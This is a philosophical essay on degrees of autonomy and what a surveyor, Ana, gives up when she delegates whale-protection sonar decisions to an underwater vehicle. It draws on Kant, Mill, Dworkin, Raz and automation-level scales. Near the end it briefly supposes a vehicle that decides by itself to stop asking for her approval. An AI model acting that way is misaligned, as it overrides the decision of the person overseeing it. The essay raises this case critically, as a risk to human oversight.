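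The difference between Kant's pastor and his physician helps to sort out what Ana delegates. Switching off the sonar only carries out a decision, and Kant gives her no reason to do it herself. Estimating how far away a whale is resembles the physician's work, since it is a question of fact on which someone else may know more. But how much of the map to give up to protect a whale is a question for her conscience. At stage C she answers it herself, at least roughly, by choosing two kilometres and an hour. At stage D she asks for as much map and as little harm as possible, so the system takes the place of Kant's pastor and decides how much of one to give up for the other.

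*Kant on Enlightenment* also uses two of Kant's images to distinguish two kinds of dependence. A child in a baby walker is not really walking, and a person who adopts an expert's conclusion without grasping the reasons for it is not, strictly speaking, thinking. A child in leading strings (reins for toddlers) can walk but goes where an adult steers, like a person who thinks but lets someone else guide the thinking. At stage B, Ana is like the child in the walker if she approves the vehicle's proposals unread, and like the child in leading strings if she studies each proposal but never considers anything the vehicle did not propose.

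In his *Anthropology* (1798), Kant tells of a scholar, absorbed in his books, who hears a servant scream that a room is on fire and answers that such things are his wife's concern. Leaving the household to her may have been convenient on ordinary days, but he has got so used to it that he does not recognize an emergency. Kant also remarks there that some people submit to other people's formulas partly so that they can shift the blame when they do wrong. Chiodo suspects the same motive in people who hand decisions to machines.

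### Wolff on letting others decide

Robert Paul Wolff, an American philosopher who drew on Kant, reached a more radical conclusion in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He started from the premise that people are responsible for what they do, and held that taking this responsibility means working out for oneself what one ought to do. An autonomous person may listen to advice, but she has to judge whether it is good. She can learn about her obligations from others as a mathematician learns from a colleague, by following the argument and seeing that it is valid, but not as people learn from an explorer, by taking his word for what he saw.

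Wolff defined authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. Strictly speaking, obeying someone means doing something because that person ordered it. Someone who accepts another's authority therefore stops working out what she ought to do. She forfeits her autonomy, although she remains responsible for her actions. Wolff concluded that no state can have legitimate authority over autonomous people, except perhaps a direct democracy in which everybody agrees to every law.

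Wolff also held that people can forfeit autonomy to different degrees. A patient may let his doctor decide questions of health but nothing else. Someone may submit for a limited period, or obey every order except an order to kill. Wolff can allow these degrees because he uses "autonomy" differently from Kant, for whom it is a property that a rational will cannot lose. Wolff uses the word for something that a person does and can stop doing.

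By Wolff's measure, Ana does not forfeit any autonomy just by writing the rule at stage C, provided the judgement in it is hers. She takes orders from nobody, and the vehicle follows her instructions. At stage D she leaves one question to the system for one day, which forfeits little autonomy, if any.

The usual reply to Wolff is that a person may defer to somebody for reasons she has judged herself. For example, Ana might compare the system's past surveys with her own, find that its surveys disturbed fewer whales and left fewer gaps, and decide to leave the timing to it. Wolff accepted part of this. He imagined a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders because disobedience would cause confusion. Wolff said that such a passenger has decided for himself and so is not really submitting to the captain's authority. Gerald Dworkin goes further and holds that a person can autonomously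 choose obedience itself. Kant praised Frederick the Great for telling his subjects to argue as much as they liked, but obey. People under that instruction can carry out someone else's decision while still judging whether it is right.

The reply works better for some questions than for others. Ana can check the system's estimates of how far away whales are against measured positions, but she can't check its decisions about how much of the map to give up for a whale in that way, because she needs her own view of that trade-off before she can say which surveys went well. She may have such a view without being able to put it into a formula. If she read a hundred of the system's past decisions and agreed with them, her deference would rest on her own moral judgement, at least in cases that resembled those hundred.

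### Whether a program can be a maxim

A maxim is a rule that a person makes for herself, so it sounds much like Ana's standing rule. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, makes the comparison easier by replacing Kant's word with "action plan". For example, a person's action plan may be that if she wants to catch a bus, the stop is across the street and no cars are coming, then she will cross. In a later article with the same title, Hooker and Kim (2019) remark that this conditional form is quite natural for machine instructions.

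They add that the if-part has to state the real reason for the action, in full generality. Their example is a self-driving ambulance whose designer wants to use the siren to deliver patients faster when there is no emergency. If every ambulance did this, other drivers would ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. So the designer writes a separate instruction for each pair of places and each hour of the day. Each instruction applies so rarely that no harm would follow if everybody adopted it. But the designer's real plan is to use the siren whenever it saves time, and that is the plan to test. Ana could hide a reason in the same way if she wanted to finish early and added exceptions to her whale rule for certain small squares of seabed at certain hours, without mentioning her schedule.

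A program is therefore not itself a maxim, because it need not contain the programmer's reason for acting. Ana may have chosen two kilometres out of concern for whales or only to keep her permit, and these are different maxims. The program puts her maxim into effect, but anyone who wants to know the maxim has to ask her.

Ana's maxim is harder to identify at stage D. Hooker and Kim suggest that one might also write a neural network's choice as a plan, in which the ambulance uses its siren if a network of a certain design, trained in a certain way on certain data, indicates that it should. Ana's plan would likewise be to go quiet whenever the network indicates that she should. That condition mentions the network but not the whale. She can still have a good maxim, such as relying on the most careful system available, but it is a maxim about whom or what to trust.

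Hooker and Kim apply the ethical tests to the human designer when a machine is not yet autonomous in their sense. Hooker's remarks on habit support this. He notes that people brush their teeth and drive largely by habit, but still exercise agency as long as they choose for themselves when to do so. Ana's rule is a little like a habit she has given the vehicle. The comparison is limited because a driver can break out of the habit when a child runs into the road.

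In *Autonomous Reboot*, White reports that Ryan Tonkens reached a similar conclusion by considering the machine. Tonkens argued that a robot whose programmed rules fix everything it does is not free, and so is not a moral agent in Kant's sense. White thinks people could, and even should, build machines with full Kantian autonomy. That dispute does not affect Ana's vehicle at stage C, which can only follow her rule. People do any law-giving in the survey.

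Recent writing on human control of weapons uses Kantian ideas to protect the people whom a machine might kill. Battaglia describes the view that nobody may leave life-and-death decisions to a machine, however well it performs, because doing so treats persons as objects of calculation. The roboticist Ronald Arkin disagrees, arguing that it would be unethical to give up weapons that could reduce casualties. Battaglia sides with Arkin's critics, but her own account of control draws more on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza than on Kant. She also draws on Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that a person who is merely present while a system runs may not meaningfully control it, because control also requires the relevant knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Ana at stage C may have the knowledge and the intention, but for a day she has no opportunity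 to intervene.

### Applying a rule takes judgement

The most serious objection to the idea that a standing rule lets a person decide in advance comes from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (A133/B172). To apply a rule, a person has to tell whether the case in front of her falls under it. If she used a second rule to tell this, she would have to tell whether the case falls under that rule too, and so on. At some point she must judge without a rule. Kant calls judgement a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instruction. He says that a doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still stumble when applying them. In the preface to the *Groundwork*, he says that moral laws also require a judgement sharpened by experience to tell where they apply.

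Suppose that at stage C a whale calls from 2.1 kilometres away and swims straight towards the vehicle. Anyone who was listening and cared about whales would switch off the sonar, but the vehicle carries on because the whale is outside the limit. Ana could have added a clause about approaching whales, but the vehicle would then have needed a rule for what counts as approaching, such as two successive calls, the second closer than the first. A whale circling at a safe distance would sometimes meet that condition, and one that called only once on its way in would not. More clauses would prevent some mistakes, but no list of clauses can include the judgement that the list is wrong about this whale.

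One answer is that Ana exercised her judgement beforehand. It takes a good deal of judgement to apply the rule "Stop when a whale is too close", but a machine can follow "Stop when the estimated distance falls below this figure" because that takes almost none. By replacing the first rule with the second, Ana judged a whole class of cases at once, which explains why the rule is hers in a way that the regulator's was not. But she judged the cases as she imagined them, and nobody judges whether the whale that actually comes is the kind she had in mind. Kinsey met the same difficulty when his vent-hunting vehicles relied on his assumptions in places where those assumptions might not hold.

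A learning system deals with the problem differently. Kant allowed that examples can sharpen judgement, and he called them its baby walker, which people who lack the natural talent can never do without. The system at stage D has learned from examples, and it might go quiet for the whale at 2.1 kilometres even though no clause covers that case. Kant would probably not have called this judgement, because he attributed judgement to beings who understand the concepts they apply. The system might still do better by the whale than Ana's rule would, but Ana did not make the judgement, or whatever takes its place. At stage C she decides how close is too close, but no one is there to notice when her answer doesn't fit. At stage D the system may respond to the unusual whale, but it also decides much of what Ana had decided for herself at stage C.

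None of this reduces her autonomy in Kant's sense, since she remains a being who can give herself the law. At stage C she gives up using her judgement on the particular case, which matters more the more the cases vary. If her rule only told the vehicle to switch off its lamps at the surface, she would lose almost nothing, because one surfacing is much like another. Whales differ in where they swim and whether they call, so she gives up much more when she leaves the sonar to a rule.

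## Accounts on which autonomy has degrees

Kant's moral autonomy belongs equally to everyone with a rational will, so delegation cannot reduce it. Most later philosophers who write about personal autonomy mean something a person can have more or less of. They disagree about what it consists of, so an arrangement that substantially reduces Ana's autonomy on one account may not reduce it at all on another.

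### Using one's own faculties

The chapter on individuality in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) has influenced most later writing about autonomy, though Mill did not use that word in the book. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice 1999) opens with a passage from the chapter. Mill writes that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an "ape-like" faculty of imitation, while someone who chooses for himself uses all his faculties: observation to see, reasoning and judgement to foresee, activity to gather materials for the decision, discrimination to decide, and firmness to hold to the decision.

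A person can use more or fewer of these faculties, so self-rule in Mill's sense has degrees. How much of it Ana exercises at stage C depends on how she arrived at her rule. If she reads the records of earlier surveys, works out how far this sonar carries, thinks about a calf swimming near the limit and settles on two kilometres, she has used everything on Mill's list except firmness, which the vehicle makes unnecessary. If she copies the two kilometres from another team's plan because that is what teams usually do, she has only imitated, even though the vehicle behaves identically. Mill accepted learning from others but thought that adults should interpret experience in their own way, so Ana could adopt the other team's figure after checking that it suited her site.

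Stage D is worse for Ana on this account. She may use her faculties to choose a good system, but not to decide how much of the map a whale is worth. Mill imagined machines in human form that built houses, fought battles, tried lawsuits and said prayers, and he thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. He was worried about what becomes of people. He admitted that a person might be guided onto a good path without using his faculties, so stage D could still be better for the whales.

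### Endorsing one's own motives

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by this craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire that he does not accept as his own. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but Gerald Dworkin used the same structure to explain autonomy in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981). He holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, and that this identification must meet certain procedural constraints, which hypnosis, for example, would violate.

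Neither condition depends on who carries out an action, or when. Suppose that at stage D Ana hands the sonar to the system because she has judged it careful, and she is content to be someone who relies on good tools. She meets both conditions. Now suppose that at stage A she insists on working the switch herself because she cannot bear to share the credit for the survey, and she despises this vanity. She has far more control at stage A, but she acts on a motive she does not endorse, so on this account she is more autonomous at stage D.

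Autonomy can have degrees on Frankfurt's test, even though the test seems yes-or-no for any single desire, because people can endorse a motive half-heartedly and because they have many motives. Vice also points out that how alienating it is to be moved by a desire one rejects depends on how significant the desire is.

Critics ask why second-order desires should have any special authority, since manipulation can produce them too. If a third-order desire has to approve a second-order one, a fourth must approve the third, and so on. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two replies to this regress. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman rely on how a person's attitudes are structured, while Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele rely on the process by which she acquired them.

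Other critics doubt that reflection deserves special weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports Sarah Buss's argument that acting on a whim sometimes expresses what a person cares about most better than acting after critical appraisal. If Buss is right, Ana's rule may be less her own than it seems. In her cabin, she might endorse a short distance because she thinks a good professional finishes on schedule. At stage A, hearing a calf on the hydrophone, she might hit the switch before she had time to think about the schedule, and doing so could reveal more of what she cares about than her rule does.

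### The monastery and the army

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin accepts that, on his account, someone who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery or the regimentation of an army is not, for that reason alone, less autonomous. If a monk can give up most of his daily choices without losing autonomy, Ana can surely give up one choice for a day.

The words "for that reason alone" are important because a life of obedience could reduce autonomy for some other reason. For example, people who repeatedly leave decisions to others may become worse at judging. Mill thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Laitinen and Sahlgren ask whether growing deference to algorithms will impoverish people's capacity for self-determination. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, accept that people can give up part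 of their autonomy by using technology, provided they can decide when and in what form. But they warn of "passive over-reliance", in which a person stops acting independently because she is overconfident in a system or tired of managing everything herself. These are arguments about what might happen, without measurements of a decline.

Suppose Ana leaves the sonar to the system on every survey for ten years. In the first year, she could have said how much of the map she would give up to protect a whale, and she sometimes disagreed with what the system did. By the tenth, her only view is that the system usually gets it right. She still endorses the arrangement as strongly as before. But Dworkin came to define autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and then accept or change them. If ten years of delegation have weakened that capacity, she is less autonomous by his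 definition. His claim about the monastery still holds for the decision to enter it, but the monk may be less autonomous twenty years later.

Not every lost skill matters in this way. If Ana can no longer judge a whale's distance by ear, she has lost an expertise that most people never had. Losing all sense of what a whale is worth to her would be more serious. Delegation could also give her more time for judgement, just as Formosa's Sally is free to read because a robot fetches the tea. Writing a new rule for each site may well exercise Ana's judgement more than reacting to one call after another.

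Vice argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack autonomy. She tests his account on several characters, including Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens identifies completely with serving a great gentleman, and for decades he trusts Lord Darlington's judgement on political questions. Darlington turns out to have been helping the Nazis. Stevens later reflects that he cannot even claim to have made his own mistakes. Vice concludes that autonomy requires a more radical kind of reflection than Dworkin describes, and the ability to act on its results.

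She and Dworkin disagree partly about whether autonomy is a capacity or the exercise of one. If it is a capacity, Stevens might have it all along without using it, and Ana loses none of it in a day at stage D unless her judgement fades. Vice objects that an unused capacity gives a person no real control over her life. Laitinen and Sahlgren similarly hold that a person who has the capacity but does not exercise it is not fully autonomous. On their view, Ana starts losing autonomy on her first day at stage D, although one day's loss is small.

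### Options, independence and other people

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, says that autonomy is a matter of degree. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, which requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrates the need for options with two imaginary people. A man trapped in a pit has enough food but only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so her choices are all desperate and she can think only about survival. Neither has an adequate range of options.

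Ana gives up one option at stages C and D, but she gains a day for other things and still has plenty of options in her life as a whole. A worker who spent her entire career approving ten-minute proposals at stage B might be closer to the man in the pit. Autonomy also depends on independence, so if Ana's employer threatens to dismiss anyone who refuses to use the learning system, she has lost some autonomy before the vehicle enters the water, however good the system is.

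Raz's theory of authority in the same book also bears on delegation, although he was writing about law and government. In his view, a person normally has good reason to follow an authority's directives if doing so helps her act better on the reasons that already apply to her. He makes an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. On this theory, Ana should usually defer to a system that estimates distances better than she does, but she should not let it choose her friends, even if it would choose well. The trade-off between whales and map is harder to classify. Someone who thinks it has a correct answer, and that the system is more likely to find it, will treat it like the distance estimates.

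On relational accounts of autonomy, a person forms her values and learns to make decisions through her relations with others, so she does not have autonomy before she has those relations. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, trace the influence of these accounts largely to work that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar published in 2000. Kempt and colleagues think that a machine could help by giving someone a moment to reflect, especially when the people around her are oppressive. If Ana were junior and had an overbearing chief scientist, she might find it easier to insist on silence at stage B, when a proposal to go quiet is already on the screen.

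Marina Oshana's stronger relational view directly contradicts Dworkin's. Rubel, Castro and Pham explain in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) that, on her account, a monk whose order controls every part of his life lacks autonomy, even if he chose to join and that choice fits his deepest values. She argues that self-government requires actual power over one's own affairs. By the same reasoning, a successful, independent woman who longs to defer to a controlling partner but has not managed to live that way is autonomous, because she has the power to run her life even though it does not match her values.

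The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that accounts like Oshana's reserve the word "autonomous" for lives philosophers approve of, because they deny it to someone who freely and rationally chooses to live under another's command. Oshana could reply that she is describing how much power the monk has, and that she can still think he chose well. Dworkin and Oshana may then both be right, since he is addressing whether the vow was the monk's own and she is addressing how much the monk now decides.

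The dispute matters most in practice when someone wants to take the decision back. Two monks may follow the same timetable, but if one could leave next month and the other has no money, trade or friends outside, the second has much less power over his life. Ana, like the first monk, can change course. She can write a different rule before the next launch or, if her employer still has the cable, go back to steering the vehicle herself.

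Losing the alternative might also change what Ana wants. Rubel and colleagues describe an employee whose boss keeps passing her over for management posts, and who comes to think those posts are unattractive. After years of being refused a cabled vehicle, Ana might similarly decide that live control is overrated, and she would then endorse her delegation sincerely. Christman's test is whether she would still feel that this preference was her own if she thought carefully about how she came to hold it.

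| Account | What comes in degrees | Verdict on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | Use and development of one's own observation, reasoning and judgement | Small loss if she works out the rule herself; larger if she copies it or stops judging |
| Frankfurt and Dworkin | Endorsement of the motives one acts on | No loss in itself, if she endorses her reasons for delegating and nobody has manipulated her |
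| Raz | Mental abilities, range of options, independence | Small loss, unless it leaves her few worthwhile options or somebody forces it on her |
| Oshana | Actual power over one's own affairs | Larger loss the harder it is to take the decision back |

### One decision and a whole life

Some of the disagreement in the table arises because the accounts measure different things. Philosophers distinguish local autonomy, which concerns a particular decision or part of life, from global autonomy, which concerns a life as a whole. Decisional autonomy is local. Rubel and colleagues imagine Ali, who runs most of her life as she pleases but whose employer keeps giving her projects she dislikes. She has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy at work. Bari is poor, lives in an isolated community and must care for her relatives and obey her husband, but she has a lot of freedom in how she does these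 things. She has some local autonomy but lacks global autonomy.

At stage D Ana loses local autonomy over the sonar for a day, but her global autonomy barely changes. Dworkin says his account is about global autonomy, which one can assess only over long stretches of a life. This makes his claim about the monastery easier to accept, because a monk who has built his life around a vow he believes in may be directing that life more than a man who drifts from one small choice to the next.

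Global autonomy depends on the importance of local decisions as well as their number. Laitinen and Sahlgren cite Charles Taylor's observation that restricting someone's religious practice is serious, while making her stop at red lights hardly affects her autonomy. Drivers encounter red lights far more often than restrictions on their religious practice. Someone who delegates a thousand trivial choices a year might therefore lose less autonomy than someone who delegates one important choice.

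### Having enough autonomy, and having more of it

On a threshold view, everyone with enough capacity for self-rule is entitled to the same respect, even though some people have more of this capacity than others. Laitinen and Sahlgren call the capacity a "range property", a term from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls compares it to being inside a circle, where some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. An adult who can weigh reasons and form her own values has the full right to make her own decisions, even if a wiser neighbour would make better ones.

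On a scalar view, each improvement in judgement, options or power makes a person somewhat more autonomous, even above the threshold, and each loss makes her somewhat less so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is a difficulty for people who base equal respect on autonomy. Richard Arneson argues that if people vary in the abilities that autonomy requires, it is hard to see why their autonomy should earn them equal moral status. A scalar view also makes it harder to justify a general ban on paternalism (interfering with people for their own good), because some people are less able than others to judge what is good for them. Defenders of a threshold, however, need to show that they have not placed it arbitrarily.

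The two views can be combined if they answer different questions. A threshold determines who has the right to decide, while a scale describes how much self-rule that person exercises. Ana is above any reasonable threshold at every stage, so she is as entitled to run her survey at stage D as at stage A. A colleague could not take over the survey on the grounds that Ana had delegated most of the decision and was now only slightly autonomous. But because she is above the threshold at all four stages, only a scale can measure how much self-rule she loses between them.

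### Boden's three dimensions

In 1996 Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, proposed that autonomy varies by degree along three dimensions. Wheeler presents them as aspects of control over an agent's behaviour. The first is how far the mechanisms that direct the agent's behaviour have been shaped by its own experience rather than fixed at the start by a programmer. Through different experiences, two agents that begin identical may come to respond differently to the same situation.

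The second dimension is how far the agent generates these mechanisms itself instead of receiving them from an outside designer. Wheeler's example is Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of flocking birds. Each virtual bird follows three rules, which are roughly to keep some distance from its neighbours, not stray too far from them and match their speed. The birds form flocks that stay together as they pass obstacles, although no rule describes a flock. Boden's third dimension is how far the agent can reflect on its own mechanisms and modify them, as people do when they consciously examine how they think.

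Wheeler treats the three dimensions as the axes of an "autonomy space", in which higher values mean more autonomy. He finds the account incomplete even for its purpose, because it doesn't properly capture an agent's ability to form a plan for its own life and revise it in light of experience.

Boden devised the dimensions for agents and machines, not for measuring what a person loses when she delegates. Between stages C and D the vehicle moves along the first dimension, because the learning system's behaviour depends on past surveys and the rule-following vehicle's does not. Ana's scores would show no loss, because her experience has shaped her as much as before and she can reflect on her own thinking just as well. Scoring Ana and the vehicle as a single agent would not help, since the combined score might rise at stage D because the system was making more of the decision.

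The idea that autonomy has several dimensions may still be useful for Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mackenzie and Suzy Killmister treat human autonomy as having separable dimensions. But separate dimensions don't automatically combine into one scale. One arrangement ranks higher than another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. If each is better on a different dimension, neither ranks higher until somebody decides how much each dimension counts.

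### Why stages B and C have no obvious order

Two dimensions are enough to show the difficulty. Response is the extent to which Ana can react to the whale that actually comes, and standard is the extent to which she has decided for herself how close is too close.

At stage B she reads every proposal carefully and can reject any of them, so she does well on response. She can act if a whale turns towards the vehicle, for example. But the vehicle's designers chose what triggers a proposal to go quiet, and she may never form her own general view about distance. At stage C she has formed one and put it into the rule, so she does better on standard than at stage B, but worse on response because she can't respond at all for a day.

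Stage A is at least as high as B and C on both dimensions, because she hears the whale and applies her own standard to it. Stage D is no higher than B or C on either dimension, because she cannot respond and has left the standard largely to the system. This gives a partial ranking, with A at the top, D at the bottom, and B and C between them but not ranked against each other.

Somebody might try to rank stages B and C with numbers. Suppose stage B scores 3 for response and 1 for standard, while stage C scores 0 and 3. If response has weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and standard has weight 1 − *w*, then stage B scores 3*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 2*w*, and stage C scores 3(1 − *w*). Stage B ranks higher if *w* is more than 0.4, and stage C if it is less.

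The scores are as doubtful as the weight. They were meant to show only that C is higher than B on standard, and a score of 10 for C would show that equally well. With that score, stage B ranks higher only if *w* is more than 0.75. At a weight of 0.5, the higher-ranked stage changes from B to C, although the facts about Ana, the vehicle and the whales are the same.

The choice between B and C is still not arbitrary, because Ana has good reason to give response more weight where whales behave unpredictably than where they nearly always pass at a steady distance. The weights that suit one survey may therefore be wrong for the next, even if Ana uses the same vehicle.

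## Which parts of a decision are handed over

Stages B and C are hard to rank partly because Ana keeps different parts of the decision at each. Somebody has to set the goal, which here includes deciding how much of the map a whale is worth. Somebody or something then has to gather information, produce options, choose one and carry it out. Someone may also watch what happens, and someone may be able to override it. Ana can hand over any of these seven parts and keep the others.

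| Part of the decision | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C | Stage D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the end | Ana | Ana | Ana, in advance | Ana in part, in advance |
| Gathering information | Ana | Ana and vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Producing options | Ana | Vehicle | Ana, in advance | Vehicle |
| Choosing | Ana | Ana | Ana, in advance | Vehicle |
| Carrying out | Ana | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
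| Watching | Ana | Ana | Nobody | Nobody |
| Overriding | Ana | Ana | Nobody | Nobody |

At stage D Ana sets the end only in part, because she leaves the trade-off between whales and map to the system.

Some of the entries overstate her control. At stage B, for example, she chooses only from the options the vehicle proposes. It might never propose surveying the far end of the site first and coming back when the whale has gone, and she might never think of that herself. Whoever lists the options has some control over the decision, even if someone else chooses among them.

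The parts also depend on one another. Ana needs to watch at stage C to know when to override. If she could watch but not override, she would see the whale coming and be unable to help it, although she might write a better rule next time.

### Sheridan's ten levels

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, they made it for undersea teleoperation, the steering of underwater machines from a distance. The scale therefore suits Ana's survey well.

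At level 1 of Sheridan's scale the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless she vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for her. It always tells her afterwards at level 7, tells her if she asks at level 8, and tells her if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores her. (Mindell's "perfect five" refers to a one-to-ten scale of the same kind.)

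Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when Ana doesn't answer. Suppose the vehicle proposes switching off the sonar while she is fetching coffee. At level 5 the sonar stays on until she comes back, and at level 6 it goes off when her time to object runs out. Level 6 is better for the whale here and probably closer to what Ana wants, but the opposite is true if the vehicle proposes switching the sonar back on. The scale doesn't specify how long she has to object, so two seconds and ten minutes both count as level 6, although two seconds gives her hardly any chance to veto.

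For the sonar, stage A is level 1 and stage B is level 5. Stages C and D are both level 7 if the vehicle always provides a full log when it returns, and both level 10 if it reports nothing. They share a level on both this scale and the scale of user involvement, even though Ana has made the choice in advance only at stage C.

Two versions of stage B can also be at the same level but leave her with different powers. One vehicle plays her the whale's call and displays its estimate of the whale's distance. Another shows only the words "go quiet for ten minutes?" and a button. Both are level 5 because they need her approval, but the second gives her almost nothing to base it on unless she happens to be listening to the hydrophone.

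Miller and Parasuraman noted that such scales are most useful for one subtask at a time, and that a single rating for a whole job is an average. At stage B, for example, the vehicle might steer at level 9 and handle the sonar at level 5. The average rating of 7 would not describe either subtask.

### Four functions instead of one

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this problem by rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each of them to a different degree. Software that picks whale calls out of the hydrophone's noise and estimates their distance, but leaves the sonar switch to Ana, would be hard to place on Sheridan's single scale. In this model it would rate high on the first two functions and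 low on the other two.

The scheme was meant to help designers decide what to automate. Parasuraman and colleagues, like Mindell, thought that automation changes people's work instead of simply replacing it. So they wanted designers to consider first how each choice affects the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. A vehicle might therefore be poorly designed if Ana relied on it so much that she stopped listening herself, even if most of its proposals were right.

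Stages C and D still look the same, because the vehicle performs all four functions at both. They differ in what Ana did before the launch, which robotics researchers seldom count towards autonomy. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers and found 235 that stated or implied a definition of robot autonomy. In 178 of these, autonomy meant how little a human operator does while the robot is running. Only 18 used a form of autonomy that concerns what humans do beforehand.

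Kim and colleagues propose keeping the two apart. Like Formosa, they deny that a person must lose whatever a machine gains. A swarm of drones can actively pursue a goal while its operator is also busy. Similarly, the evening Ana spends working on her rule does not reduce what the vehicle does the next day.

### Whose values the choice follows

These scales mostly measure how much of the work the machine does and who may interrupt it. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, point out that Sheridan's levels take the machine's abilities for granted and describe a relationship, namely who is responsible for starting a behaviour, stopping it or intervening in it. They propose a measure of the machine itself. A robot's *behaviour potential*, BP, is the set of all the courses that events could take under its program within a time limit. Its *success potential*, SP, is the set of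 those courses that reach the goal. Its *fulfilment* is the size of one set divided by the size of the other:

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

A robot with a fulfilment of 1 always succeeds and needs no help. For example, a thermostat that runs a powerful enough air conditioner has a fulfilment of 1 if its whole task is to keep a room at or below a certain temperature, even though it can do almost nothing else.

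The vehicle's fulfilment depends on what counts as success. Suppose Ana's day at stage C could go in 200 ways, and success means switching off the sonar whenever the estimated distance falls below two kilometres. The vehicle does this in all 200, so its fulfilment is 1. If success instead means that no whale comes to harm, and whales come to harm in 30 of the 200, the same behaviour gives a fulfilment of 170/200, or 0.85. At stage D, fulfilment can't be calculated until somebody decides how large a gap in the map counts as failure, which Ana left open.

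A scale can also grade systems by who sets the goal. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels from Bernard Zeigler. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives that somebody has set, one at the middle level adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the highest develops its own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues object to systems at the highest level without responsible human oversight. The vehicle is at the lowest level at stage C and perhaps the middle one at stage D, and it never invents an objective. But at stage D it settles a conflict between two objectives that Ana gave it. The scale doesn't cover this choice, where her values matter most.

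Two learning systems could leave Ana the same parts of the decision, and so score the same on every scale described so far, but make different choices. One trained on a conservation group's surveys might go quiet for a whale five kilometres away, while one trained on a gas company's surveys might wait until the whale is within five hundred metres. If Ana picks the first system because she shares the conservation group's priorities, its choices will follow her values fairly closely, even though she makes none of those choices herself.

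Ana may have no such choice. *Moral control and ownership in AI systems* (Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar, 2020) observes that designers can leave moral control with people, diminish it, or prevent it by supplying ready-made answers. A vehicle at stage B diminishes Ana's moral control if its makers designed it never to propose silence for a whale more than five hundred metres away. She still approves or rejects every proposal it sends her, but she never gets to decide about most of the whales she cares about.

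### Deciding who decides

If Ana handed over all seven parts, she would still have the second-order decision about who or what decides. This decision is central to the recommendations on autonomy in AI4People, a set of ethical principles for artificial intelligence that Luciano Floridi and colleagues published in 2018. AI4People proposed that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to take, which it called "meta-autonomy", a slightly different use of the word from Wheeler's. People should give decisions up only for overriding reasons, such as a machine's greater efficacy, and any delegation should remain overridable in principle, so that they can always return to "deciding to decide again".

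*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) grades human and AI members of a software team on four separate kinds of authority: to carry out a task, break it into smaller tasks, start it, and modify the collaboration itself. The last is close to a second-order decision. Suppose that at stage B the vehicle could decide to stop asking for Ana's approval because she had given it so often. That would move her to something like stage D without her approval, although she had approved every other step.

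Wheeler takes from Dennett the point that giving up control can be rational, as when the tennis players spin a racquet. This is hard to reconcile with Floridi and colleagues' demand that every delegation remain overridable "in principle". The spin is a fair way to choose who serves only because neither player may ask for another after seeing the result. Floridi and colleagues could reply that the players remain free to use a different method at their next match. It would then matter whether a person must be able to take back the current delegation or only future ones. Ana at stage C cannot withdraw her delegation for this trip, but she can withdraw it before the next one. Whether that is enough to make it overridable "in principle" is unclear.

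A harder case arises when a person may still take a decision back but has lost most of the practical power to do so. Suppose Ana's contract lets her return to steering the vehicle live whenever she likes. Since she moved to stage D, however, her employer has sold the cable, dismissed the pilots and promised clients four sites in the time one used to take. If she now decided that the system was too dangerous to whales, she would need a new cable, several months and a lot of someone else's money, and the clients might leave in the meantime. Her permission to return to live steering is therefore worth much less than it was.

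Floridi and Josh Cowls illustrated their version of the principle in 2019 with a pilot who can turn off the autopilot and regain full control of the aircraft. The pilots of flight 447 also regained control, but they were surprised and out of practice. The power to take a decision back is worth little unless the person notices when she needs to use it and still has the equipment, time and skill to do so.

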